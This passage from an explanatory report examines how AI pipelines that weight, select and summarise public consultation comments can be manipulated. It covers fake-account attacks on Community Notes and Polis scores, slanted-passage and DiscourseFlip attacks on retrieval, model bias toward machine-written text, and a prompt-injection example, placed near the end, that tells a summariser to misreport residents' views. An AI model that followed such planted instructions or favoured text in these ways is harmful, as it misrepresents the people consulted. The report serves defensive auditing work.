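Somebody who works two jobs, or isn't confident writing in English, may join a tenants' association or a union so that it will draft the letter for them. Under the square-root rule, if 200 people sign the same letter, each loses 93% of the weight their own comment would have had. Their opponents might include a few hundred professionals who write their own comments and keep full weight. The rule also gives organisers a reason to have a language model reword the letter for every member, which would make an honest campaign harder to distinguish from a flood of generated comments.

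Deleting whole families could also let a campaign's opponents discredit it by submitting fake copies of its letter. Under the square-root rule, fake copies would slightly increase the letter's total instead.

The UK's consultation on plain cigarette packaging shows how much the result can depend on the rule. It drew the largest response to any UK public consultation, according to Maani and Gilmore, as cited in a Clarín article republished by Central de Noticias Madariaga. Campaigns supplied all but 2,444 of the 668,433 responses, or 99.6% of the total if every response is counted. If all the campaign responses were one family, the square-root rule would count them as 816 voices, or 25% of the total. If they were ten families of equal size, it would count them as 2,581 voices, or 51%. An analyst's decision about whether two versions of a postcard belong to the same family could therefore change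 the result more than thousands of respondents could.

Maani and Gilmore link the campaigns to tobacco companies' use of mass recruitment and postcards, which is a good reason to tell readers who organised the responses. But the campaign total combines responses from both sides of the debate.

An Australian case shows more clearly that the people who send a comment may not have written its words. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reports on a University of Melbourne study of submissions about vaping reforms. The lead author, Michelle Jongenelis, read all 1,405 submissions from people who said they used e-cigarettes and found that 370 (26%) contained text from a template supplied by an organisation led by the vaping industry. A big tobacco company had funded the campaign, which did not disclose the funding.

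The study objects that the industry avoided declaring its interest by having vapers send its arguments. It does not claim that the vapers were fake. One voice per family would count the 370 as one person, and the square-root rule would count them as 19, although some may have added their own experiences to the template. Under either rule, the government still would not learn who wrote the template, which is what it most needed to know.

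Operators can avoid much of this conflict by using different counts for different questions. They can count every sender they have reason to think is real when reporting how many people object. When ranking the reasons, they can count each family once, or show how many people gave a reason in their own words and how many signed a letter containing it. A summary might say that 400 people opposed the proposal, 200 of them by signing a letter from a named association, so that readers can decide how much weight to give the signatures.

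Finding out which senders are real takes more work than measuring similarity. The operator can contact a random sample from each family and estimate the share of its members who are genuine:

family total = n × estimated genuine share

Suppose the estimate is 95% for the form letter and 5% for each generated family. The letter then counts as 190 voices and the ten generated families together as 50, which gives 42.3% opposition, better than any result in the table's middle column. As with any check on senders, the operator would also need to compare reply rates. At 60 messages per family, this check would take 660 messages.

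### Scores that reward agreement across groups

An operator can also judge a statement by how varied its supporters are instead of how many it has. Bridging systems give a high score to statements supported by people who usually disagree with each other. A thousand extra votes from one side should then make little difference. The method needs participants to rate one another's statements, so it suits a platform such as Polis better than an ordinary web form.

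*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes two ways to calculate such a score for two groups. One takes the lower of the groups' agreement rates. The other, which Polis uses, multiplies the rates together. The two scores were closely correlated in the paper's datasets.

An agreement rate based on a handful of votes is unreliable, so it makes sense to pull it towards one half. Gelauff documents a simple adjustment of this kind in the formula that Polis uses to choose the next statement: add one to the number of agreements and two to the number of votes. With the same adjustment, the consensus score is:

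score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

If 80 of 100 people agree in each of two groups, the score is (81/102)², or 0.63. If fake voters then form a third group in which only 5 of 100 agree, the score falls to 0.63 × 6/102, or 0.04. The fake group has pushed a broadly popular statement below one that half of each group supports, which would score 0.125.

The fake group cannot promote an unpopular statement nearly as easily. If 95 of its 100 members agree but only 20 of 100 agree in each genuine group, the score is again only 0.04. But the fake group can choose among statements that are already popular. Suppose five statements each score 0.63, and the fake voters back one and reject the other four. The statement they back then scores 0.59 and the others score 0.04. A summary that reports the area of strongest agreement would report the statement the attacker chose.

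Group size barely affects this veto. A fake group of 100 has the same effect whether the genuine groups contain 100 people each or 10,000. The veto does require the software to put the fake voters in a group of their own. If all 100 are placed in a genuine 100-person group instead, that group's rate falls to 86/202 and the score falls to 0.34, which is still a large drop.

An auditor can recalculate the score leaving out one group at a time. If the score jumps from 0.04 to 0.63 without a particular group, the auditor should check how and when that group's members arrived. The jump alone doesn't prove the group is fake, because a small group of wheelchair users might reject a plan that everybody else likes. Protecting such minorities is a main reason to multiply the rates, and an operator who removes the veto to stop fake groups also takes it away from genuine ones.

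There is little evidence about how often people attack Polis conversations, although Gelauff excluded two of 271 over concerns about vote integrity.

### What Community Notes shows about manipulation

Much better evidence comes from Community Notes, a system on the social media platform X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems.

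The software does not ask raters about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from their past ratings, using this model:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous rater u is, and i_n is how helpful note n is to people in general. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political leaning. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as strong for i_u and i_n as for f_u and f_n, so the software tends to attribute support for a note to shared viewpoint where it can. The main condition for publishing a note is that i_n exceeds 0.40.

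Suppose that μ is 0.17 and all raters are average in generosity. A partisan note might have an i_n of 0.1 and an f_n of 1. The model predicts a rating of 0.77 from a rater at 0.5 on the scale and −0.23 from a rater at −0.5. More praise from the first rater's side fits that pattern, so it does little to raise i_n. A note with an i_n of 0.5 and an f_n of 0 gets a predicted rating of 0.67 from both raters, and X can publish it.

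A rater's apparent viewpoint depends only on past ratings, so one person can exploit the model by controlling accounts that seem to disagree with each other. When those accounts all support the same note, the model treats this as agreement between opponents. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested how far this manipulation could go by adding simulated ratings to X's public data. Several of them work on Community Notes for X's sister company xAI, so they know the system well but have an interest in its reputation.

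They found that fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes in the lower half of the quality scores above the threshold. That figure assumes the attacker's accounts can appear anywhere on the scale of viewpoints. Within the narrower range that their simulated accounts reached, it was 7.0%. Notes that began closer to the threshold were easier to promote, and for all notes scoring below 0.40, the share was 27.2% in the narrower range. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could cross the threshold with so few added ratings.

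Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify ten accounts. They tested only the core model, but X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. Accounts that already appear to come from both sides would easily meet the last requirement. Looking for accounts that act together is a stronger defence, especially if an attacker reuses the same accounts.

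X has since added a safeguard that an operator could adapt for a consultation. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, then recalculates each note's score using only the ratings it requested. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not publish the note. Attackers cannot choose which accounts X asks, so if X asked 1% of accounts about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the estimated cost to around $3,000. That estimate comes from a simple cost model, not from measuring attacks on the live system.

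In a consultation, the operator could invite a random sample of participants to rate each statement and compare their ratings with everybody else's. Volunteers could still rate whatever they liked. The main difficulty is getting enough invited ratings for each statement when most people stay for only a few minutes. The sample also helps only if fake accounts are a small share of those the operator might invite, and in the invented consultation they are half.

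Attackers can also use ratings to keep good notes from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source software on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Because the researchers had created the notes, they knew which ones were helpful. When about 20% of raters marked down helpful notes with one political leaning, the software published none of the targeted notes. Notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from their own side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress at least 90% of the targeted notes.

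The software removes raters whose ratings too often disagree with the final decisions. In the simulations, this filter worked well while bad raters were rare, but it failed when about 12% of raters gave low ratings to every helpful note, because their ratings had changed the decisions that the filter compared raters against. An operator who removes participants for disagreeing with the consensus risks the same failure, and will also remove honest people with unusual views.

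These percentages would be hard to reach on X, where 12% of the 1.15 million people who have rated notes is about 138,000 accounts. They are much easier to reach in a small consultation. With 1,000 genuine participants, 53 fake ones would make up 5% of the total and 250 would make up 20%. The simulations may not predict exactly what would happen there, but they suggest that bridging offers little protection when fake accounts are as common as real ones.

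Bridging can also leave out good material even when there is no attack. Truong and colleagues found that, with only honest raters and a realistic number of ratings per note, the software failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes under favourable conditions and more under others. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. The two tests also differed in other ways, but missing ratings probably explain much of the gap. An operator using such a score should therefore ask people to rate a short list of statements rather than thousands.

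### Summaries that reward informative agreement

Most consultations collect comments but not the ratings needed to calculate a bridging score. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a way to score sources using only their text. They designed it for search engines that summarise several web pages, some of which may be false or contain instructions to the model. It aims to make accurate writing the best way for an author to get a page into the summary.

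To score a source, the system has a language model write a draft summary from other sources and splits the draft into claims, such as "The museum opens on Tuesdays". The model then records whether each source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claims come from other sources, so an author cannot choose which ones their page is tested against.

The system then compares the source with each of the others:

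score = rate of agreement on the same claim − rate of agreement on different claims

Subtracting the rate of agreement on different claims removes agreement that has nothing to do with the content. Two pages that contradict every claim agree 100% of the time, whether the system compares their stances on the same claim or on different ones, so their score is zero. If half the claims are true and two pages are each right about 95% of them, they agree 90.5% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different ones, which gives a score of about 0.4.

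More generally, the expected score for sources i and j is:

2π(1 − π) × α_i × α_j × η_i × η_j

Here π is the share of claims that are true, α is how often a source takes a stance, and η is how much more likely a source is to support a true claim than a false one. In the example, α is 1 and η is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, for both pages. The system averages a source's scores against all the others, drops sources below a threshold, and writes a new summary from the rest.

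Jiang and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. For each question they generated accurate pages, a short but accurate page, a deceptive page and a page containing a prompt injection. In a separate test they added four pages that contradicted every claim. They also tried 43 questions with real web pages, adding a prompt injection to one inaccurate page for each. The table shows how often the summaries answered correctly:

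| Test | Ordinary summary | Best majority method tested | Incentive-aligned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 25.1% | 38.6% | 72.3% |
| ClashEval (questions with conflicting evidence) | 15.6% | 38.4% | 77.1% |
| ClashEval with four pages contradicting everything | 7.7% | 9.5% | 74.2% |
| 43 questions with real web pages | 46.3% | 46.3% | 65.9% |

These are large improvements. In the third row, the four contradicting pages had the highest simple majority scores because they agreed with each other, but their new scores were close to zero.

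For that test, however, Jiang and colleagues dropped sources that scored below 0.01, rather than the 0.06 they used in the main experiments. The four added pages reduced the accurate pages' agreement with the other sources, so the accurate pages scored only about 0.03, and the original threshold would probably have excluded most of them too. An operator who did not know about the added pages would have no obvious reason to lower the threshold.

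The results with real pages are also less clear. The improvement there is about eight questions, and a check with another model found that roughly 23% of the dataset's labels were doubtful. The page with the injection scored 0.021, much lower than the others. The deceptive page scored 0.047, almost the same as the weakest accurate page at 0.049.

### Facts, opinions and organised groups

These experiments tested factual claims, and the method's guarantees assume that every claim is true or false. An opinion such as "The library should open on Sundays" is neither. If an operator applied the score to opinions, it would favor people who agreed with the larger side.

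Suppose the 1,000 genuine commenters are 600 supporters and 400 opponents of the proposal, and each takes a stance on a list of claims. Half the claims are in favour of the proposal and half are against it. Everyone supports their own side's claims and contradicts the other side's. Two people on the same side always take the same stance on the same claim, and do so about half the time on different claims, so their score is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two people on opposite sides never take the same stance on the same claim, so their score is about 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A supporter therefore averages about 0.1 and an opponent about −0.1. Removing everyone who averages below 0.06 would remove every opponent, and the summary would show unanimous support.

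Adding the 1,000 generated comments reverses this. Opponents now average about 0.2 and supporters about −0.2, so the threshold removes all 600 supporters. Counting every comment would give 70% opposition, while this method would give 100%. Real people agree with parts of both sides, which would weaken the effect, but the score would still bias the summary towards whichever side had more comments.

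Jiang and colleagues recognise a version of this problem for factual claims. If ten sources say one thing and one says the opposite, their method provides no basis for preferring the one. They suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation. A search engine can do that for an official timetable, but a consultation cannot reasonably give some residents more say because of their reputation.

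Short comments are also at a disadvantage, because a source's overall score depends on how many of the other claims it addresses. The method does not penalise a source for raising a point that nobody else mentions, as long as nobody contradicts it. But if two well-informed residents each address a tenth of the claims, their expected score falls from about 0.4 to 0.004. In the main experiments, the short accurate page averaged 0.039 on one set of questions and 0.053 on the other, both below the threshold. A resident who writes two accurate sentences about a broken ramp could fall below the threshold for the same reason.

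The test with four contradicting pages does not show that the method can resist a coordinated group with a consistent story. Those pages were easy to discount because their stance did not depend on the claim. If five pages instead contained the same false story, three contained the true one, and half the claims came from each version, the same arithmetic would give the false pages an average of about 0.07, enough to pass the original threshold, and the accurate pages about −0.21.

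The method's guarantees do not cover this case because they assume that sources do not copy one another and that the other sources are informative on average. Jiang and colleagues expect an earlier step to remove near-duplicates. In a consultation, that leaves the operator with the original problem, because the matching software may miss paraphrases.

The method could still help with the factual claims in comments, such as how many buses serve a street or whether a ramp is out of order. An operator could use it to decide which of these claims to check or repeat, while counting opinions separately and without excluding anyone for a low score. Jiang and colleagues report a cost of about $0.07 for a question with seven sources, which would come to roughly $20 for 2,000 comments if the number of claims stayed the same.

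## Which comments language models favour when they select and summarise

A summary can give some comments far more space than others even when its counts and weights are accurate. Suppose an operator has removed every generated comment from the invented consultation, and 100 of the remaining 1,000 people worry about parking. The model quotes three of them and bases its paragraph on the wording of a fourth. Those four people then represent the other 96 in the summary, although each submitted only one comment and none gave the model instructions.

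Comments can gain this influence when software selects which of them the model reads or quotes. A large consultation may not fit into one prompt, so a pipeline may retrieve the comments whose embeddings lie closest to a question, or ask a model to pick representative ones. Comments can also gain influence when the model writes the summary. It may paraphrase a well-organised comment at length and reduce a rambling one to three words, or draw more heavily on one part of its input. In the 3,000-opinion experiment described earlier, the order of the opinions affected the summaries.

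An auditor should measure selection and writing separately, because a perfectly fair sample of comments can still produce a slanted summary.

### Do models prefer model-written text?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether wording can sway a model's choice between two descriptions of the same thing. They collected 109 product listings, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, all written by people, and had five language models write their own versions. A model then saw one human-written and one machine-written version of an item and recommended one. The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order. They also asked 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text, to choose without knowing who wrote each version.

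The table shows how often models and people chose the machine-written version:

| Kind of text | GPT-4's version, models choosing | GPT-4's version, people choosing | GPT-3.5's version, models choosing | GPT-3.5's version, people choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so some of the models' preference for them may reflect quality, such as clearer writing. However, the models chose GPT-4's version 17 and 12 points more often than people did. Clarity is a poor explanation for the models' preference on products, where people chose GPT-4's version only about a third of the time. The human percentages come from only six people, and a different six might have given quite different results.

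The two versions could also differ in content. For products, the models wrote from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, so both versions should have contained much the same facts. For films, the models had only the title and year, so they may have described different parts of the plot. The product result, which is also the largest, is therefore better evidence about wording.

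Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the same data to find out whether each model favours its own text or machine-written text in general. The measure is simple:

own-model premium = average preference when a model judges its own text − average preference when it judges another model's text

For products, the two averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 points. Across all three kinds of text, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of five points, so a large one is unlikely. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses a business interest in the question. The data are public, though, so anyone can recalculate the figures.

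If models favour the same kinds of comments, checking the selection with a second company's model may not remove the bias, and an attacker would have less need to find out which model the operator uses. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, however, so current ones may behave differently.

Other research on self-preference is mixed. Żatuchin applied the same calculation to results from Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one generated passage, and found an own-model premium of 14.8 points. But a model's own passage will usually contain the answer it would have given anyway, so that preference may have little to do with style. According to Żatuchin's review, Yang and colleagues tested 20 models as judges of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own and nine marked their own down. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic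 Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang studied recruitment, where applicants use models to refine their CVs, and found that the bias varied between models.

A preference that looks modest in pairs can matter a lot when a model picks quotations from a long list. Suppose that 10 of the 100 comments about parking are machine-written. A model that chooses machine-written text in 70% of pairs, as with GPT-4's film summaries, favours it by odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. If the same odds apply across the whole list, the expected share of quotations from machine-written comments is:

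(10 × 2.3) / (10 × 2.3 + 90) = about 21%

With the 89% preference measured for products, the share would be 47%. Nobody has shown that odds from pairwise comparisons apply to lists of 100, so these figures indicate only how large the effect might be.

In this example, people who wrote without help lose space. The ten machine-written comments may all come from real residents who used a model to tidy their English, and an operator has no reason to give them less weight. But they should not get two to five times their share of the quotations either. Laurito and colleagues worry about a "gate tax", in which people would have to pay for a good model to avoid being at a disadvantage.

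### Why some search systems rank generated text higher

Pipelines that retrieve comments by embedding can favour machine-written text before any language model reads it. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrieval systems on 14 collections in which human passages had machine-written counterparts with the same meaning. They subtracted the machine-written share of each query's top five results from the human share, giving higher positions more weight. A score of −0.2 means that machine-written passages took 60% of the weighted places and human ones 40%.

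The results depended heavily on each system's training. Five of the systems had learned from search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. These five favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of system and collection, although some differences were small enough to be chance. General-purpose embedding models, which an operator is more likely to use for grouping comments, gave mixed results.

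One of the collections, Touché-2020, contains arguments on debated questions, so it resembles a consultation more than the others do. The five relevance-trained systems gave machine-written arguments 58% to 62% of the weighted places, and the five general-purpose models gave them 38% to 59%. An operator therefore cannot predict the direction of the bias without testing the model. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword search also varies in which texts it favours, so it is no easier to predict.

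To test whether training on relevance labels caused the preference for machine-written text, Huang and colleagues took three systems that had never seen such labels and trained them on a standard set of labelled web searches. All three then favoured machine-written text more than before. On one collection, the share of weighted places that a system called Contriever gave to human passages fell from 64% to 51%.

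The likely reason is that passages marked as relevant, like machine-written ones, tend to be more predictable to a language model and to use slightly more specific vocabulary. A retrieval system trained on relevance labels can learn to reward these properties even when they have nothing to do with the query. However, the correlation between predictability and ranking score was very weak, at 0.02 to 0.03 in absolute value, so predictability can be only a small part of the explanation. Length does not explain the preference. The machine-written passages were often shorter, but the relevance-trained systems still favoured them after the researchers lengthened them.

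This evidence complicates the argument that models merely prefer clearer writing. A search system may well learn to favour fluent text because fluent passages were more often useful in its training data. That can help someone looking for a train timetable, but in a consultation it would favour residents who write fluently, whether or not their reasons are common. An operator can defend choosing quotations for their clarity, provided that another part of the pipeline decides which reasons to quote.

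### A social platform's own summaries

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, measured selection and writing separately on Weibo, a large Chinese social platform. Weibo publishes AI summaries of the discussion under some popular hashtags and identifies the posts each summary uses. The researchers collected 2,421 summaries, the 22,172 posts they drew on and 644,485 posts under the same hashtags. On average, each summary used nine posts out of about 266.

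A separate model scored the emotional tone of every text, typically from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive):

| Text | Average tone |
|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 |
| Posts the system selected | 0.45 |
| Summaries | 1.04 |

Selection made the material slightly more positive, but about nine-tenths of the total gap of 0.65 arose when the model wrote the summary from the selected posts. Replacing Weibo's selection with a perfectly fair sample would therefore probably still leave the summaries too positive.

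The significance tests in Liu and Zhang's study overstate the evidence for bias in selection. Liu and Zhang found a significant difference between the selected posts and all posts for 1,939 of the 2,421 hashtags. But their test treated the median score of the selected posts as exact, even though it usually came from only a handful of posts. Nine posts drawn at random would often differ significantly on that test too. The average gap of 0.06 is a better guide, because random errors should largely cancel out over so many hashtags. They also noticed that the system tended to select posts by influential users, such as institutions with verified accounts, which could explain a more positive tone.

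For writing, the gap of 0.59 has a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.62, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The scoring model may account for part of the gap, because it could score a tidy paragraph about an angry discussion as more positive than the angry posts, even if the paragraph reports every complaint. Asking people to rate a sample of the summaries against the posts would show how much of the gap comes from style.

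These results may not apply elsewhere. Liu and Zhang point out that the Chinese government has long promoted "positive energy" in online discussion, which may influence how companies there build and train their systems. A council using a different model could find no such gap, or a gap in the other direction. It can check with the same method, which needs only the full set of comments, those selected and the summary.

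### Writing for AI answers

Marketers already try to shape web content so that AI systems will find and cite it, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2023 paper, by analogy with search engine optimisation. Żatuchin reports that Wu and colleagues worked out rules for the web content that Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer, and found that the three systems shared 79% to 84% of them. One version of a text can therefore suit several systems.

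A marketer who posts on a public forum such as Reddit to get quoted in AI answers may unintentionally distort research on public opinion. If a researcher later has a model summarise the discussion, the model may quote those posts more often than others, for the same reason that a search assistant would.

Two recent papers tested deliberate attempts to change the opinions that AI answers express. Both studied question-answering systems that retrieve a few passages and have a model write an answer from them, not systems that summarise comments.

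Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, examined passages that are factually correct but favour one side of an open question. Because retrieval returns only a few passages, several slanted ones can crowd out other views. The passages contain no false claims for a fact-checker to find and no instructions for a prompt-injection filter to catch. Wu and Saxena report that adding them significantly shifted the stance of the answers and that existing defences mostly failed to prevent this.

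Their own defence depends on measuring a passage's stance from its embedding. They take passages with varied views on one topic and find the direction in which their embeddings differ most. If u is that direction and E(d) is the embedding of passage d, then:

polarisation score of d = u · E(d)

Passages for and against tend to score on opposite sides of the average. On 350 passages about 50 questions, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with ratings by GPT-5.2, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. This shows strong agreement with another model but is not direct evidence of agreement with people. Wu and Saxena say that filtering out retrieved passages whose scores looked out of line reduced bias in the answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6.

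The filter would be risky in a consultation, because strong views are part of what the organisers want to learn. A resident who will lose her bus to work may write a comment with an extreme score. The score is more useful for auditing, which doesn't require removing any comments. If the average score of the comments a system selected is far from the average of all comments on that topic, the selection has probably favoured one side.

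*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that spreads the manipulation over many related questions. Someone who wants to change opinions of an industry, for example, could influence answers about its companies, costs and history, and leave the most obvious question alone. Each answer may look reasonable by itself while the set leans one way. The researchers calculated that the attack needed about seven added documents for every 100 target questions, compared with 20 to 500 for the earlier attacks they examined.

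In the researchers' user study, 51% of participants moved towards the stance the attack was meant to promote. More than 85% either thought nobody had manipulated the answers or misidentified the target. This is worrying for operators who rely on readers to notice a slanted report.

How far these results transfer depends mainly on how many comments the model reads. Five slanted passages make up half the evidence if a system retrieves ten, but only about 0.5% if an attacker adds them to the 1,000 genuine comments in the invented consultation and the pipeline reads everything. The attacker would then need many more comments, or wording that the model strongly favours. But some tools work in the same way as the systems that the researchers attacked, retrieving a few comments each time an official asks a question such as "What do residents say about parking?"

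The lesson from *DiscourseFlip* also applies to reports that cover many subtopics. A campaign could add a few slanted comments to each subtopic, so that no single subtopic looked unusual. An auditor who checks subtopics one at a time could miss this, so auditors should also check whether the selected comments lean the same way throughout the report.

### Taking the choice away from the model

The simplest way to stop a model from choosing the comments it favours is to select them at random before it reads any. Every comment then has the same chance of being included, regardless of who wrote it or how polished it is. Random sampling does not correct for large numbers of generated comments, however. In the invented consultation with the generated comments included, a random sample of 200 would contain about 100 of them.

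The sample also has to be reasonably large. If 40% of the comments on a proposal are against it, nine comments drawn at random will usually include between one and six opponents. In a sample of 200 from the 1,000 genuine comments, opposition would usually be between 34% and 46%. A sample of that size may still miss small groups. If ten people mention a missing ramp, there is about an 11% chance that the sample will include none of them. Operators should therefore sample only when the model cannot read everything, and calculate percentages from the full dataset.

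Stratified sampling reduces this risk. The operator divides the comments into groups, perhaps by neighbourhood or the answer to a tick-box question, and draws at random from each. This can guarantee that people from a small village appear, but only if the operator thought of that group beforehand and the form collected the information needed to identify it.

The operator can also set a quota for each cluster of comments that give the same reason. In the earlier example, genuine commenters gave 18 reasons and generated comments added two more. If the operator draws ten comments at random for each reason, only 20 of the 200 comments are generated, compared with about 100 in the plain random sample. The sample given to the model would cover every genuine reason, including the eight against the proposal that a short list of the largest topics would omit.

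Under the quota, supporters fill half of the sample because they give ten of the 20 reasons, although they make up 60% of genuine commenters. Anyone who estimated opposition from the sample would report 50%. An attacker could also invent 20 reasons instead of two and fill more than half of the places. If a model chooses the ten comments for each reason, its bias towards certain wording affects the sample again. Quotas therefore work best when comments are chosen at random within each cluster and totals come from a source other than the sample.

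Shuffling the order of the texts deals with position bias. Żatuchin examined 27 sets of comparisons from Laurito and colleagues' experiment for which the data recorded the order. In the typical set, position decided about 40% of the choices, meaning that the model picked the text in the same place in both orders. The bias also varied widely between sets. In one set, a model picked the first text 92% of the time, while in another a model picked the second text about 90% of the time.

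If comments reach the model in order of arrival, an attacker could exploit any tendency to favour certain positions by submitting early or late. Randomising the order prevents this with almost no disadvantage to genuine contributors. But a single shuffle still gives some comments a favourable position by chance, so it is better to run the selection several times in different orders and keep the comments that the model chooses most consistently. This multiplies the cost of running the model by the number of shuffles.

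Shuffling removes the advantage of position but not the preference for certain wording. It can even make that preference harder to see. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time and, in the remaining 20%, picks machine-written text nine times out of ten. With the order balanced, the overall preference is:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

An auditor who saw only the 58% would think the model was nearly neutral. Recording the position of every comment, as Żatuchin recommends for future experiments, would let the auditor separate the two effects.

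Operators can try to reduce the preference for certain wording by having a model rewrite every comment in the same plain style before selection. The evidence comes from a different task. Żatuchin reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) had models judge pairs of answers and found that rewriting both answers into one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. If rewriting lowered the preference for machine-written text from 70% to 60%, halfway to an even choice, the machine-written comments about parking would get 14% of the quotations instead of 21%.

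Rewriting also removes things that people meant to include. "I'm frightened to cross that road with my kids" might become "The respondent has concerns about road safety". The second version would be grouped with the right comments, but a summary based on it would leave out the fear and the children. Rewriting can also remove dialect, jokes and anger, and the model may misinterpret comments from people whose English is least standard. An operator can reduce these problems by using the rewritten versions only to select comments, then giving the originals to the model that writes the summary. But this also gives up any benefit of having that model work from plainly written comments.

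For retrieval, Huang and colleagues tried a correction that leaves the text alone. They took pairs of human and machine-written passages, averaged the difference between their embeddings, and removed that direction from every passage:

corrected embedding = v − (v · n)n

Here v is the original embedding and n is the average difference, scaled to a length of 1. Across five retrieval systems and five collections, 10% to 67% of the bias remained after correction, depending on the system. Once an operator has n, the correction takes very little computation. General-purpose embedding models sometimes favour human text, though, so an operator should measure the bias before trying to correct it.

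Sampling, quotas and embedding corrections only change which comments are selected, so they would have left most of the Weibo gap in place. To address the writing stage, an operator can score the tone of the summary and its source comments with the same method and have someone redraft passages where the two differ. A word limit for each theme, based on the full comment counts, would stop one eloquent comment from filling a paragraph. The model would still decide which details to keep, so a person needs to compare at least some of the paragraphs with their source comments.

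### When people read the summary before they comment

Some platforms show a summary while the discussion is still open, so a biased summary could influence the next comments. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social platforms. Participants who saw AI summaries wrote comments closer in meaning to those summaries. Their comments were also of higher quality, with no systematic increase in toxicity, but these participants took part less in the conversations.

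A participant's response may resemble a summary because they are addressing its points, not because they have changed their mind. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on opinions more directly in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated topics, some with an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw none. Putting the summary at the top of the page strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy preferences.

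The form of the summary may also matter. In an experiment with 144 people, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, compared written summaries of a discussion with percentages of commenters who agreed or disagreed. They report that the percentages amplified social effects, which is a reason to be cautious about showing a running total that may still include AI-generated comments.

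Liu and Zhang found little sign that summaries on Weibo changed what people posted next. They compared 2,209 hashtags with summaries to 2,728 without, before and after each hashtag's last appearance on the list of popular searches. The tone of posts changed by 0.04 less after positive summaries than without summaries, and by 0.01 more after negative ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

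That result does not contradict the experiments. Weibo users at the time had to scroll down to a folded summary and click on it, so many may never have read one, whereas the experiments showed people the summaries directly. Liu and Zhang also measured only emotional tone, which could stay the same even if people started giving the reasons they had just read. They cite mixed findings from shopping sites. Alavi and Nozari (2025) found that summaries of earlier reviews made later reviews less varied in topic, while Su and colleagues (2024) found that they made later reviews richer in content.

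If summaries affect the reasons people give, removing generated comments at the end will not fully correct the data. Suppose the generated comments cause an interim summary of the invented consultation to present cost as the main objection, and 300 more genuine opponents then read that summary. Without it, 20% of them (60 people) would have mentioned cost. If 30% (90 people) now do, the extra 30 comments come from real people who may sincerely hold that view. No detector or identity check should remove those comments, so the final report will still overstate how many people would have raised cost on their own.

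An operator can avoid this by hiding the summary until each person has submitted a comment, but seeing the summary first might have helped people write better comments. An operator that wants to keep that benefit can show the summary to a random half of participants and compare the reasons the two halves give. The comments from the half that did not see it are also a cleaner record of what people would have said unprompted.

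## Instructions planted in comments

A commenter can also change a summary by including instructions to the model, which is called prompt injection. This gives the model a new task, whereas persuasive wording makes it more likely to pick or repeat a comment. In the invented consultation, one of the 1,000 genuine commenters might add an instruction to report that residents overwhelmingly reject the proposal. A human reader would find the instruction strange and ignore it, but a model may follow it, and the summary would then misreport the views of the other 999 people.

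### Why a model may follow a comment

The model receives the operator's instructions and the comments as a single sequence of words and word fragments, so it has to infer from wording and position which sentences to follow and which to summarise. Ordinary software doesn't have this weakness. When a spreadsheet counts the rows marked "against", the text of a comment can't change how it counts.

Developers try to reduce the confusion by labelling the parts of the input. The operator's instructions go into a "system" part, the comments usually go into a "user" part, and training rewards the model for giving priority to the system part. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a comment. But it is a learned tendency, and the model may still follow a comment that looks enough like an instruction.

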